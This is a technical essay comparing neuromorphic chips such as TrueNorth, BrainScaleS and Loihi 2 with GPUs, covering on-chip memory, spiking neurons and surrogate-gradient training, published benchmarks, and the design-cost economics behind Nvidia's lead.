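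He was right that SRAM costs more than DRAM, since an SRAM cell needs six transistors and a DRAM cell needs only one and a capacitor, but he gave no source for the factor of ten. The GPU he used as an example had 5 billion transistors and 4 gigabytes of external memory. TrueNorth had slightly more transistors but only about 53 megabytes of on-chip memory, about 1/75 as much.

His other figures need more correction. In the table, an update means one multiplication and one addition, or one spike passing through one synapse.

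| Quantity | Cannell's figure | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses on one HICANN chip | 128,000 | 114,688 | *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* |
| Updates per second on eight HICANN chips | 1 trillion | 0.36 trillion at most | Schmitt and colleagues |
| Synapses on TrueNorth | 256 million | 268 million | *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* |
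| Updates per second on TrueNorth | Similar to a GPU | 3 billion in use | Modha |
| | | 58 billion at peak | *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* |
| Updates per second on a GPU | 1 trillion | 0.35 to 0.44 trillion on a GTX 680 | Coates and colleagues |
| | | 1.4 trillion at peak on one K80 GPU | Jouppi and colleagues |

The HICANN figure of 0.36 trillion assumes that every synapse receives 40 spikes a second in biological time. The two brain models reached 0.2 and 0.55 trillion on an entire wafer, which has 48 groups of eight chips. The 3 billion for TrueNorth is its 65 milliwatts multiplied by its 46 billion operations per watt.

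Cannell's figures were therefore about right for the GPU, a few times too high for HICANN's maximum and far too high for TrueNorth. The corrections strengthen his conclusion, because the GPU was ahead in speed as well as in memory. Matching the peak of a K80 card would take about 1,450 TrueNorth chips running at 3 billion updates per second each. Those chips would draw only 94 watts, but they would need more than 6,000 square centimetres of silicon, based on Indiveri and Liu's figure of 4.3 square centimetres per chip, compared with about 11 for the K80's two GPUs. Even at TrueNorth's published peak, matching the K80 would take 75 chips. IBM had deliberately run the chip slowly to save power, so it needed much more silicon to reach the same speed.

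### Connections and stored weights

Cannell said that competitive networks had 1 to 10 billion synapses. That range is reasonable for connections but much too high for stored weights in most image networks of 2015. AlexNet has 724 million connections and 61 million weights. VGG-16, a larger network from 2014, has about 15 billion connections and 138 million weights. Connections outnumber weights because convolutional layers use the same filter weights for many connections.

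AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and the layer has 96 × 363 = 34,848. The network applies every filter at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. The number of connections is therefore

$$34{,}848 \times 3{,}025 = 105{,}415{,}200$$

A GPU stores the layer's weights as 32-bit numbers in about 140 kilobytes and uses each one 3,025 times per image. If every connection needs its own synapse, the layer takes up 39 per cent of TrueNorth's synapses.

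The five convolutional layers have only 2.3 million weights but 666 million connections, enough to fill two and a half TrueNorth chips. The other three layers share no weights, so they have 59 million weights and 59 million connections, which would fit into less than a quarter of one chip. On a GPU, however, those three layers take up about 96 per cent of the memory used for weights. On BrainScaleS, the whole network would need 17 of the 20 wafers.

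These are minimum figures. Esser and colleagues put convolutional networks on TrueNorth by limiting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 and using two synapses for each. At two synapses per weight, AlexNet's first layer would occupy nearly four fifths of the chip, and it would not fit their scheme anyway, because a filter could have at most 128 inputs. Their networks came close to the best accuracy of the time on several small tests, but the most accurate one for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth as many pixels as in AlexNet's images, needed 31,492 cores, or nearly eight chips. They ran that network in simulation.

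Sharing weights also matters for training. When a GPU trains a convolutional layer, it adds up the corrections to a weight from all 3,025 positions and changes one stored number. On a chip with separate synapses, something would have to make the same change to every copy. TrueNorth's synapses cannot learn, while HICANN's learn by each adjusting to the timing of the spikes it handles, so copies of one weight would come to differ. A synapse with only 16 levels would also lose corrections as small as the change from 2 to 1.95 in the earlier training example. Esser and colleagues avoided this problem by training on GPUs, which kept a more precise hidden version of each weight.

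The limit on capacity was less severe for networks that did not share weights. The 11.2-billion-weight network that Coates and colleagues trained on 64 GPUs would have needed 42 TrueNorth chips or about 260 BrainScaleS wafers, if their one-bit and four-bit synapses, respectively, had been precise enough. Part of HICANN's disadvantage came from its old manufacturing process, as Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion with Cannell. TrueNorth, made at 28 nm like the K80, could hold a respectable number of connections, but it could not efficiently hold the convolutional networks that had made GPUs famous.

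Cannell's point about compression is correct in principle. In *Deep Compression* (2015), Han, Mao and Dally shrank AlexNet's weights from 240 megabytes to 6.9 megabytes with no loss of accuracy. If TrueNorth's 53 megabytes were ordinary memory, they could hold seven copies of the compressed weights. But TrueNorth's fixed synapses could not hold even AlexNet's first two layers. Compression also does not always make a network run faster. In *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), Xu, Banerjee and Gupta note that removing weights in an irregular pattern adds the work of tracking the rest and can leave arithmetic units idle.

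Spiking chips can share weights. Indiveri and Liu describe a spiking FPGA design with 64 convolution modules, each covering 64 by 64 pixels and storing a filter of up to 11 by 11 weights. When a spike arrives, the module applies the filter around the spike's pixel, which takes at most 121 updates. Stanford's Neurogrid also used one synapse circuit for spikes from many sources, and SpiNNaker kept its synapses in external DRAM. Cannell's argument therefore applies to HICANN and TrueNorth, whose designers chose to give each connection its own circuit, but much less to neuromorphic chips in general.

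### When the whole network fits

On-chip storage works best when the network fits on the chip and inputs arrive one at a time. TrueNorth could detect objects in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames per second while using 63 milliwatts. A battery-powered camera could supply that much power, but not the hundreds of watts a K80 needs.

A larger network can also fit if spread over enough chips. Modha described a long-term aim of 4,096 TrueNorth chips with a trillion synapses, running on 4 kilowatts. IBM got as far as boards with 16 chips. The objection to Cannell is that external memory is cheap only per bit. If a service needs answers quickly, many chips that read their weights at full speed may be worth more than a few that mostly wait for DRAM.

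IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, supports this objection. It has no fixed synapses, so many connections can share a weight. Its 224 megabytes of on-chip memory easily hold ResNet-50, an image network with about 26 million weights. NorthPole ran this network about 22 times as fast as a GPU made on the same 12 nm process, using a twenty-fifth of the energy. Using the same process makes this a fair test of the design, though by 2023 buyers could choose GPUs made on much newer processes.

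Language models have since created a large market for fast inference. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses all its weights for each token. With a single user, the batch size is 1, the worst case under the roofline model. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so if the weights take up 70 gigabytes, it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for that user.

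*A Scalable NorthPole System* (2025) describes a rack of 288 of IBM's NorthPole cards. The rack ran three copies of a model with 8 billion weights. Each copy served 28 users and took 2.8 milliseconds per token, so each user got about 360 tokens per second. That is very fast, but the rack used more than three cards per user.

The American company Groq faced the same problem. Its first chip had 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and no external memory for weights, so a 2024 demonstration of a 70-billion-weight model used 576 chips. Nvidia nevertheless licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a rack of 256 Groq chips, with 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, to work alongside its GPUs.

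Cerebras, another American company, leaves its wafers uncut, as Heidelberg did. Its third-generation wafer, made at 5 nm, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about 2,000 times the space occupied by the weights on a BrainScaleS wafer. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second for one user on Cerebras hardware running Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Nvidia's newest GPUs at the time reached 1,038. At 16 bits each, the model's weights would fill 19 wafers. In February 2026 OpenAI began using Cerebras wafers for a coding model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second.

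All of these results are for inference. To train large models, Cerebras keeps the weights in separate memory units and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time.

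## Spiking neurons and training by gradient descent

Neuromorphic chips of the mid-2010s usually combined on-chip synapses with spikes, though a chip can have either without the other. Spikes can save energy, but they made networks hard to train. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would alter the network's output, but a slight change usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires.

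### A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking hardware uses some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its running total of inputs, called the membrane potential after the voltage across the wall of a nerve cell, leaks away over time. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* gives a rule that amounts, for a single neuron, to

$$V[t] = \lambda V[t-1] + \sum_i w_i x_i[t] - S[t]\,V_{th}$$

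Here *x* is 1 if an input has just spiked and 0 otherwise, *w* is that input's weight, *λ* is the fraction of the potential that remains from one time step to the next, and *V*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold. *S* is 1 if the neuron fires because its potential has passed the threshold, and 0 otherwise, so each spike lowers the potential by *V*<sub>th</sub>.

Take a neuron with a threshold of 1, a *λ* of 0.5, and two inputs, A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3:

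| Step | Inputs that spike | Potential before the test | Output | Potential afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | None | 0.60 |
| 2 | None | 0.30 | None | 0.30 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.05 | Spike | 0.05 |
| 4 | B | 0.025 + 0.30 = 0.325 | None | 0.325 |

The neuron fires on step 3 because two spikes arrive together before the effect of the first spike has fully decayed. If the same three spikes had arrived on steps 1, 3 and 5, in the order A, B, A, the potential would have peaked at 0.71 and the neuron would not have fired. TrueNorth's neurons follow a similar rule, but their potential gains or loses a fixed whole number at each step, while this neuron's potential loses a fraction of its value.

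An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number, such as 5. A spiking neuron has to express that number over time. In rate coding, it sends more spikes for a larger value. Ten time steps can then distinguish 11 values, and matching the 256 values of an 8-bit number takes 255 steps, or about a quarter of a second at TrueNorth's normal speed. Higher precision therefore takes more time and more spikes, which reduces the energy savings that spikes were supposed to provide. Latency coding uses a single spike, which comes earlier for a larger value, but the receiver still has to wait for it. Delta modulation sends spikes only when the signal changes, which suits video or sound better than separate photographs.

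### Why a spike has no useful derivative

Deep networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the usual way to find that direction. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. For a weight *w* that carries the input *x* to a neuron with sum *r* and output *y* = *f*(*r*), the rule is

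$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot f'(r)\cdot x$$

where *E* is the network's error. The first factor comes from the layers nearer the output. The middle one, *f*′(*r*), is the derivative of the activation function, which measures how much the neuron's output changes when its sum changes a little. With the usual activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, *f*′ is 1 for every positive sum, so the error passes straight through.

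A spiking neuron's output is a step function of its summed input, so a small change in the sum has no effect on the output unless it crosses the threshold. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Because backpropagation multiplies each weight's correction by this derivative, almost every weight that feeds a spiking neuron gets a correction of zero, however wrong the network's answer is.

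Researchers get round this with a surrogate gradient. The network still produces ordinary spikes when it runs, but the backward calculation replaces the derivative of the step with that of a gentler function. Esser and colleagues, who trained networks for TrueNorth in 2016, used

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r} \approx \max(0,\ 1-|r|)$$

with *r* measured from the threshold. Suppose a neuron should have fired but its sum was 0.3 too low. The true derivative is 0, whereas the surrogate is 0.7. With one active input, an error slope of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.07 and the sum moves to 0.23 below the threshold. After four such corrections the neuron fires.

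The surrogate is not the true derivative, but it points in the right direction and gives the largest corrections to neurons that are close to changing their output. A neuron whose sum is more than 1 away from the threshold gets no correction under this formula, and *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* notes that weights can freeze once a neuron falls silent during training. If the network runs over many time steps, the training program must store the potentials from each step until the backward calculation reaches that step. This takes a lot of memory, which GPUs had and spiking chips did not.

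Another method avoids the problem by training an ordinary network, then converting each neuron's output to a rate or timing of spikes. The conversion is approximate and often needs many time steps. *Training Spiking Deep Networks* (2016) reduced the loss of accuracy by smoothing the response of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons so that its derivative stayed finite, and by adding noise during training to prepare the network for irregular spikes. The method worked on five datasets, including ImageNet. The paper's estimate that such networks would use many times less power on neuromorphic hardware was calculated rather than measured on a chip.

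Both methods train with conventional arithmetic, so a group that wanted a competitive spiking network in 2016 needed GPUs as well as the spiking chip.

### Convolutional networks on TrueNorth

IBM specified TrueNorth and built a prototype in 2011, a year before AlexNet made convolutional networks popular. Esser and colleagues at IBM later set out to run such networks on TrueNorth. They imposed the chip's limits during training so that the finished network would fit without further approximation.

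Esser and colleagues built their training program on an existing deep-learning toolbox and ran it on GPUs. The program rounded the hidden version of each weight to −1, 0 or 1 every time it ran the network. To stop a weight from flickering between two values, it changed a 0 to a 1 only once the hidden weight reached 0.6, and changed it back only when the hidden weight fell to 0.4. It also penalised activity in the larger networks, because fewer spikes used less energy on the chip.

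The neurons were simpler than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Esser and colleagues set the threshold to 1 and reset the potential to 0 after every tick (one of the chip's time steps), whether or not the neuron had fired, so nothing carried over to the next tick. Each neuron added up its current inputs and output a 1 or a 0, as in an ordinary neural network with very low-precision numbers. The most successful use of TrueNorth for deep learning therefore did not use the time-dependent behaviour that distinguishes spiking neurons. Esser and colleagues also considered coding values by the number of spikes, but found that the one-tick scheme gave the best accuracy for a given amount of energy.

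Because nothing carried over, the chip could accept a new image on every tick while earlier images were still in later layers. The one-chip design for small photographs had 14 layers on the chip, so an image took at least 14 ticks, or about 11 milliseconds, to pass through them.

They tested the method on eight sets of images and sounds. The images were all 32 by 32 pixels.

| Dataset | Best conventional accuracy | Best TrueNorth network (size in chips) | One-chip network | Inputs per second | Milliwatts |
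|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 91.73% | 89.32% (7.7) | 83.41% | 1,249 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 65.43% | 65.48% (7.7) | 55.64% | 1,526 | 207.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.08% | 97.46% (7.7) | 96.66% | 2,526 | 256.5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99.46% | 97.21% (7.7) | 96.50% | 1,615 | 200.6 |
| Flickr-Logos32 (company logos) | 93.70% | 90.39% (3.3) | 85.70% | 1,775 | 171.7 |
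| VAD (is anyone speaking?) | 95.00% | 97.00% (0.4) | 95.42% | 1,539 | 26.1 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds, boundaries given) | 83.30% | 81.96% (4.3) | 79.16% | 2,610 | 142.6 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds, no boundaries) | 72.10% | 73.46% (4.9) | 71.17% | 2,107 | 165.9 |

The speed and power figures come from the one-chip networks, which ran on real hardware. The larger networks ran only in simulation, because IBM had not finished the equipment for connecting chips. Seven of the eight best accuracies therefore come from a simulator, the exception being the speech detector, whose best network filled less than half a chip. The accuracies are probably sound, since TrueNorth is digital and outside users at the University of Dayton found that the simulator and chip gave almost identical outputs. But nobody had measured the speed or power of a network that needed eight chips.

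With enough simulated chips, TrueNorth networks matched or beat the best conventional result on three of the eight datasets. On traffic signs, the one-chip network scored 96.50 per cent against the best conventional result of 99.46, so it made more than six times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the one-chip network made twice as many. Esser and colleagues compared their networks only with those trained without altered copies of the training images. Adding such copies is a common way to raise accuracy, so higher conventional scores existed.

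They measured speed and power on different boards, then combined the results. Their figures leave out the sensor, the communication with the chip, and the first layer of the network, which turned 8-bit colours into spikes before the image reached TrueNorth. That layer applies 16 filters of 27 weights at 1,024 positions, which takes about 440,000 multiplications per image. At the 45 nm energy figures given earlier, these would use roughly 2 microjoules, a small amount compared with the chip's 164. Communication might use more. The paper gives no energy figures for the conventional networks, so it contains no direct comparison with a GPU.

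### From small images to large ones

On CIFAR-10, the one-chip network classified about 6,100 images per second per watt. This figure is a poor guide to efficiency on larger tasks because it doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the images.

AlexNet's images have about 50 times as many pixels, and every position needs its own synapses on TrueNorth, so the same layers would take about 50 chips. If power grew in proportion, those chips would classify about 120 images per second per watt, compared with about 20 for a K80 card running AlexNet at its rated power and peak speed. TrueNorth's lead is therefore about sixfold when the images are the same size, rather than 300-fold. This comparison is rough. It understates the lead because real programs on a K80 fall well short of its peak, and overstates it because 50 TrueNorth chips would spend extra energy sending spikes to one another.

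Reducing the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 16.6 to 10.7 per cent took nearly eight times as many cores. At constant power per core, that would lower efficiency from 6,100 images per second per watt to about 780.

Some of the hardware was used only to copy spikes from other neurons. Alom, Josue and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Versus Wide Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition on Neuromorphic System*, fitted two networks onto one chip, a deep, narrow one with 15 layers and a wide one with nine. Copying took up 1,408 of the 4,096 cores in the wide network and 384 in the deep one. The wide network still did better on datasets with many classes, so reducing the overhead by choosing the deep one meant worse results on those datasets.

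William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, went further in IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning* (June 2017), saying that any energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Dally had a rival product to sell, and Esser's figures don't support so strong a claim, because some of a sixfold lead would remain even after allowing for some loss of accuracy. The figures do show that the advantage on large images was unproven and probably much smaller than the headline number.

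### LeCun's criticism and IBM's answer

The argument over TrueNorth had started on the day IBM announced it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who had worked with neural-network chips at Bell Labs, was directing AI research at Facebook in 2014. *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (Markoff, 2014) reports that LeCun emailed journalists that the chip seemed very limited and that its performance was "not what it seems". IBM had demonstrated it by detecting pedestrians and cars in video, a task that LeCun said "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He accepted that special-purpose chips for neural networks could be useful, but he doubted IBM's design and did not expect it to overtake the fastest commercial processors.

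According to the blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015), he raised the point again in a talk the following year, objecting that spiking approaches such as TrueNorth had not beaten any existing benchmark. The post calls this unfair because he had worked on convolutional networks for two decades before they won anything.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had replied to LeCun in Markoff's article, comparing TrueNorth to the first transistor. He said the chip would take many generations to compete, but could then go into mobile phones, where "Yann's G.P.U.s" could never go. Modha, who led the project at IBM, made a more specific prediction in August 2014, writing that he expected to map existing neural-network algorithms onto the chip efficiently and to invent new ones.

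The 2016 networks partly fulfilled that promise and are IBM's best answer to LeCun. Esser and colleagues concluded that the differences between neuromorphic computing and deep learning were "not fundamental". They also argued that a single benchmark understated what the chip could do, since it could run several networks at once and allowed feedback connections as well as the one-way layers of an image classifier.

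LeCun was right about the evidence available in 2014, because a detection demonstration could not show how TrueNorth compared with the networks then winning contests. After 2016, his claim that spiking chips did badly on standard datasets was no longer true of small datasets, but IBM's results did not refute it for large ones such as ImageNet. Sejnowski was right that phones would need something that used less power than a large GPU, but from 2017 onwards phone makers added neural accelerators rather than spiking chips.

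### Machines built to simulate brains

Deep-learning benchmarks are at least partly a fair test of TrueNorth. SyNAPSE, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2008, funded the chip. The programme's manager, Gill Pratt, told Markoff that one aim was to automate some of the surveillance done by military drones, because there were too few people to watch all the video. The other was to give neuroscientists a laboratory instrument for quickly testing theories of the brain. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Specialized Processors?* (2018), by a researcher whose laboratory took part in the programme, adds that SyNAPSE was meant to advance biologically inspired algorithms along with the hardware. Its planners expected to need new algorithms, but TrueNorth ended up running algorithms that others had developed.

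Classification benchmarks don't measure what several other machines were built to do. *A Unified Software/Hardware Scalable Architecture for Brain-Inspired Computing* describes SpiNNaker's goal of simulating a billion spiking neurons in real time with a million ARM cores. BrainScaleS ran its models faster than biological real time so that researchers could watch slow processes such as learning without waiting for months.

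Simulating a brain also differs computationally from training a network. A simulation of one brain has a batch size of one, and each time step depends on the one before. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so much of the arithmetic in a full matrix multiplication would be wasted. GPUs can also simulate spiking networks and might still do better at this task, but an image benchmark can't show whether they do.

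These aims do not excuse every disappointment, because by 2017 much of the field had adopted low-power deep learning as its measure of success. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, told IEEE Spectrum that year that neuromorphic systems had small user bases and "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which they beat the alternative. TrueNorth had more than 130 users at over 40 institutions, most of whom could have found far more help with a GPU. Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that choosing a network and moving it to TrueNorth was still a challenge.

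Furber was 80 per cent confident that neuromorphic parts suitable for phones would arrive within five years. He was much surer that neuromorphic machines would help researchers study the brain. But nobody knew whether spikes were essential to how brains think or a by-product of building a computer from living cells.

### Spiking chips in 2025 and 2026

The most direct comparisons have used Intel's Loihi 2, which appeared in 2021. It has up to a million neurons in 128 cores, and in 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of the chips in a machine named Hala Point. A Loihi 2 spike can carry a whole number, while a TrueNorth spike could only be present or absent. This removes much of the overhead of rate coding and makes the chip's neurons more like those of an ordinary network.

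*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes converting an ordinary network that controlled a robot's movements into one whose neurons send only changes in their values. On Loihi 2, the converted network used 12.3 per cent of the dynamic energy (energy beyond the chip's idle consumption) that the original used on a GPU, about an eightfold saving, and handled more than twice as many inputs per second. The paper also describes Loihi 2 as about 20 times more energy efficient, but that figure is a ratio of energy multiplied by delay. The converted network positioned the robot less accurately, probably because small errors from the spike encoding and rounding built up.

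The GPU is faster when the work resembles image processing. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested the GPU and Loihi 2 on describing an image with as few stored patterns as possible. The GPU finished much sooner when the patterns could start at every pixel, but its lead narrowed when they could start only at every second pixel. Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy in all the representative cases.

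Spiking networks with built-in delays favour Loihi 2 more clearly. A delay lets a spike arrive several time steps after its neuron sent it, which helps a network recognise patterns in time, such as spoken words. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) compares such networks on Loihi 2 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a GPU. Delays raised the Jetson's energy use about sixfold, mainly because they reduced the best batch size, but barely affected Loihi 2's. With one input at a time, the Jetson spent most of its time starting programs. Each time step needed three programs, which took about 10 microseconds each to start, so starting them for 1,000 steps would take about 30 milliseconds however small the network was. The comparison fairly measures how badly a GPU runs a small spiking network, but a user who only wanted to recognise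 words could run an ordinary network on the GPU instead.

Loihi 2 can also learn while it runs, which TrueNorth could not. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) compared it with the same model of Jetson on learning new categories from a stream of data, and found that Loihi 2 was faster and consumed less energy, whether the GPU used 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. The Jetson's faster 8-bit circuits did not help with the learning step because they need large batches. The task involved learning in small increments, which is very different from training a large network from scratch.

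The measurements favor Loihi 2 in some respects. Dynamic energy leaves out idle power, which a battery must also supply, and the continual-learning study excluded data-transfer time on both machines. Intel also made Loihi 2 with an early version of its Intel 4 process, which is newer than the 8 nm process used for the Jetson's chip, so some of the saving comes from manufacturing.

*EdgeSpike* (2026) lists peak power as 4.5 watts for SpiNNaker2 and 1 watt for Loihi 2, and the energy of adding one weighted spike as 11.4 picojoules for SpiNNaker2 and 8.1 for Loihi 2. Training has improved enough that spiking networks no longer lose much accuracy, at least on small problems. Across five sensing tasks, including recognising spoken keywords and detecting faults in machines, the study's spiking networks averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for conventional 8-bit networks.

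Simulating nervous systems remains the task closest to the field's original purpose. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), Loihi 2 simulated the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm at three scales, up to its full wiring diagram. Its running time rose by less than 6 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while the running time of NEURON, a standard simulation program run on a Jetson, kept growing with the network. The Jetson drew less than twice as much power as Loihi 2, so Loihi 2 saved energy mostly by finishing sooner. But NEURON normally runs on CPU cores, and a program written for the Jetson's GPU might have narrowed the gap.

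## Design cost, sales volume and the games market

Cost is a common explanation for why so few companies built ordinary neural accelerators before 2016. A custom chip costs millions of dollars before the first sale, whereas people who played computer games had already paid for the GPU's development. The problems of HICANN and TrueNorth don't explain why there were so few, because an ordinary accelerator needs neither spikes nor a separate circuit for every connection.

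### Two advantages of selling many chips

Design cost is the one-time cost of creating a chip. Engineers also call it non-recurring engineering cost, or NRE. It is the same whether a company makes a thousand chips or ten million, so the share that each chip has to bear depends on sales. If a design costs $30 million, the shares are:

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,000 |
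| 100,000 | $300 |
| 10 million | $3 |

A start-up that sells 1,000 chips has to charge more than $30,000 for each to recover its design cost, however little the silicon costs. At 100,000 chips, the design cost is still more than $300 per chip, a large sum when a complete GTX 680 gaming card cost $499 at launch. At 10 million chips, it is only a few dollars per chip.

A large seller may also pay less to make each chip, because suppliers give discounts on big orders. "Economies of scale" covers both this saving and the spreading of design cost over more chips. A rival with a rich backer can pay the design cost once and then compete on equal terms, but higher production costs would add to the price of every chip it made.

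### What scale did for Nvidia's production costs

Nvidia has no chip factories. According to NVIDIA (2017), its production costs consist mainly of wafers, assembly, testing and packaging that it buys from subcontractors, along with boards and memory. Its rivals could hire the same contract manufacturers, known as foundries, and use the same processes.

Nvidia may have paid less for its wafers. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) put the price of a 28 nm wafer at $7,600 in late 2016. About 100 chips the size of a K80 GPU fit on one wafer, so the silicon costs about $76 per chip, or $152 per working chip if half are faulty. A discount of a fifth for large orders would save Nvidia about $30 per working chip, a tenth of what a rival selling 100,000 chips would spend on design per chip.

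Experience also raises the yield, the share of chips that work. A company that makes millions of chips soon learns which parts of a design tend to fail. It can also sell chips with a few faulty cores as cheaper models, which was easier in the games market because it had buyers at many prices. But the 28 nm process had been in production for years by 2015, and foundries learn from all their customers, so Nvidia's lead in yield was probably modest.

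Memory makers produced graphics memory in bulk for the whole industry, and a rival could buy it too, but would first need circuits to connect its chip to the memory. For ordinary memory at 28 nm, Khazraee and colleagues give typical licence fees of $125,000 for a controller and $390,000 for the circuit that sends and receives signals. These fees are design costs, so they matter much less to a company that sells millions of chips.

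Boards were cheap to design, at $37,000 to $50,000 in the same study, so Nvidia's main advantage in boards was convenience. Shops already sold its gaming cards with a cooler and a connector that fitted an ordinary computer, so a researcher could buy just one.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that none of these savings was decisive. In fiscal 2017, Nvidia spent about $41 of every $100 in revenue on production. A rival with production costs 50 per cent higher would have spent about $62 to make the same goods, so it could have matched Nvidia's prices and still had $38 left for research and other expenses. These figures are averages for the whole company, and the margin on data-centre cards was probably larger.

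### What gamers paid for

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2016 covers most of 2015. The gaming and data-centre revenue figures for fiscal 2016 and 2017 come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 4,682 | 5,010 | 6,910 |
| Gaming revenue | About 2,800, including professional graphics | 2,818 | 4,060 |
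| Data-centre revenue | About 88 in the last quarter | 339 | 830 |
| Research and development | 1,360 | 1,331 | 1,463 |

The fiscal 2015 figure for gaming comes from combining percentages in NVIDIA's annual report. The data-centre figure for that year is derived from the company's *CFO Commentary on the Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2016 Results*, which gives $97 million for the last quarter of fiscal 2016, up 10 per cent from a year earlier.

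NVIDIA's *2015 Annual Review* (2015) reports that sales of its data-centre and cloud products grew by 60 per cent in fiscal 2015. Before that increase, the company was already spending about a third of its revenue on research, $999 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2014.

In fiscal 2016, Nvidia spent nearly four times as much on research as its data-centre business took in, but its gaming revenue was more than twice the research budget. A company that sold only Nvidia's data-centre products could not have paid for research on that scale. Some of the research went into cars, mobile devices and other products of little use for training neural networks. But Nvidia describes both of its main business segments as "based on a single underlying architecture", so much of the work it did for games also improved the chips that researchers used for training.

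These accounts report revenue, not unit sales, but they allow a cautious estimate. If Nvidia received an average of $300 per gaming GPU, its fiscal 2016 gaming revenue would correspond to about 9 million GPUs. The true number was probably higher, because many gaming cards sold for less than $300 in shops, and the card's maker and the shop each took a share of that price. Sales were therefore close to or beyond the volume in the bottom row of the first table.

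The company's other measures of volume are less useful. In its 2016 review, NVIDIA counted more than 100 million people who played on GeForce, its gaming brand, and put its share of the market for separate graphics chips at nearly 80 per cent. A year later it counted 200 million players. These counts don't measure annual chip sales, and they probably wouldn't have doubled so quickly unless the company had changed how it counted.

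Games mattered less to Nvidia as its data-centre sales grew. In 2016 it introduced the P100, which it never sold as a gaming card. With data-centre revenue of $830 million in fiscal 2017, it could afford to design a chip mainly for data centres. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, so gaming now accounts for at most 7 per cent.

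### The components of design cost

Khazraee and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, modelled the cost of designing a custom data-centre chip. They divided the cost into labour, design software, licences for ready-made circuits, package design and masks.

A factory forms a chip's circuits by projecting light onto a wafer through patterned plates called masks. Each chip needs dozens of masks, and a set works for only one design. The table gives the study's prices for a full set in late 2016. The last column combines the study's estimates of how much energy the same digital operation uses on each process.

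| Process node | Set of masks | Energy per operation (28 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | 69 |
| 180 nm | $105,000 | 26 |
| 130 nm | $290,000 | 8.3 |
| 90 nm | $560,000 | 4.0 |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | 2.9 |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | 1.4 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | 1 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | 0.45 |

These prices help explain why university groups used old processes, such as 180 nm for HICANN and 130 nm for SpiNNaker, although the groups bought their masks some years earlier, when prices were different. A set of masks for 28 nm cost 21 times as much as one for 180 nm, and a group that found a serious mistake in its chip might have to buy a second set. But by the study's estimates, SpiNNaker's digital circuits used about eight times as much energy per operation at 130 nm as they would have at 28 nm. The comparison is less exact for HICANN and Neurogrid because they are partly analogue.

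Design cost therefore held back neuromorphic chips indirectly, by pushing their designers towards manufacturing processes that reduced the energy advantage they were trying to demonstrate.

Other costs depend more on the design than on the process. Khazraee and colleagues assume that an engineer who writes the chip's logic earns $115,000 a year and costs the employer another 65 per cent in benefits and supplies, for a total of about $15,800 a month. Layout engineers, who turn the logic into a physical arrangement of transistors and wires, earn somewhat less, but their design software costs $20,000 a month, more than the engineers do.

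Licence fees rise on newer processes. Licensing the circuit that drives a fast connection to other chips costs $160,000 at 130 nm, $510,000 at 28 nm and $775,000 at 16 nm. Masks make up most of the design cost of a Bitcoin-mining chip, which hardly needs such circuits, but a neural accelerator needs them to exchange data quickly with neighbouring chips.

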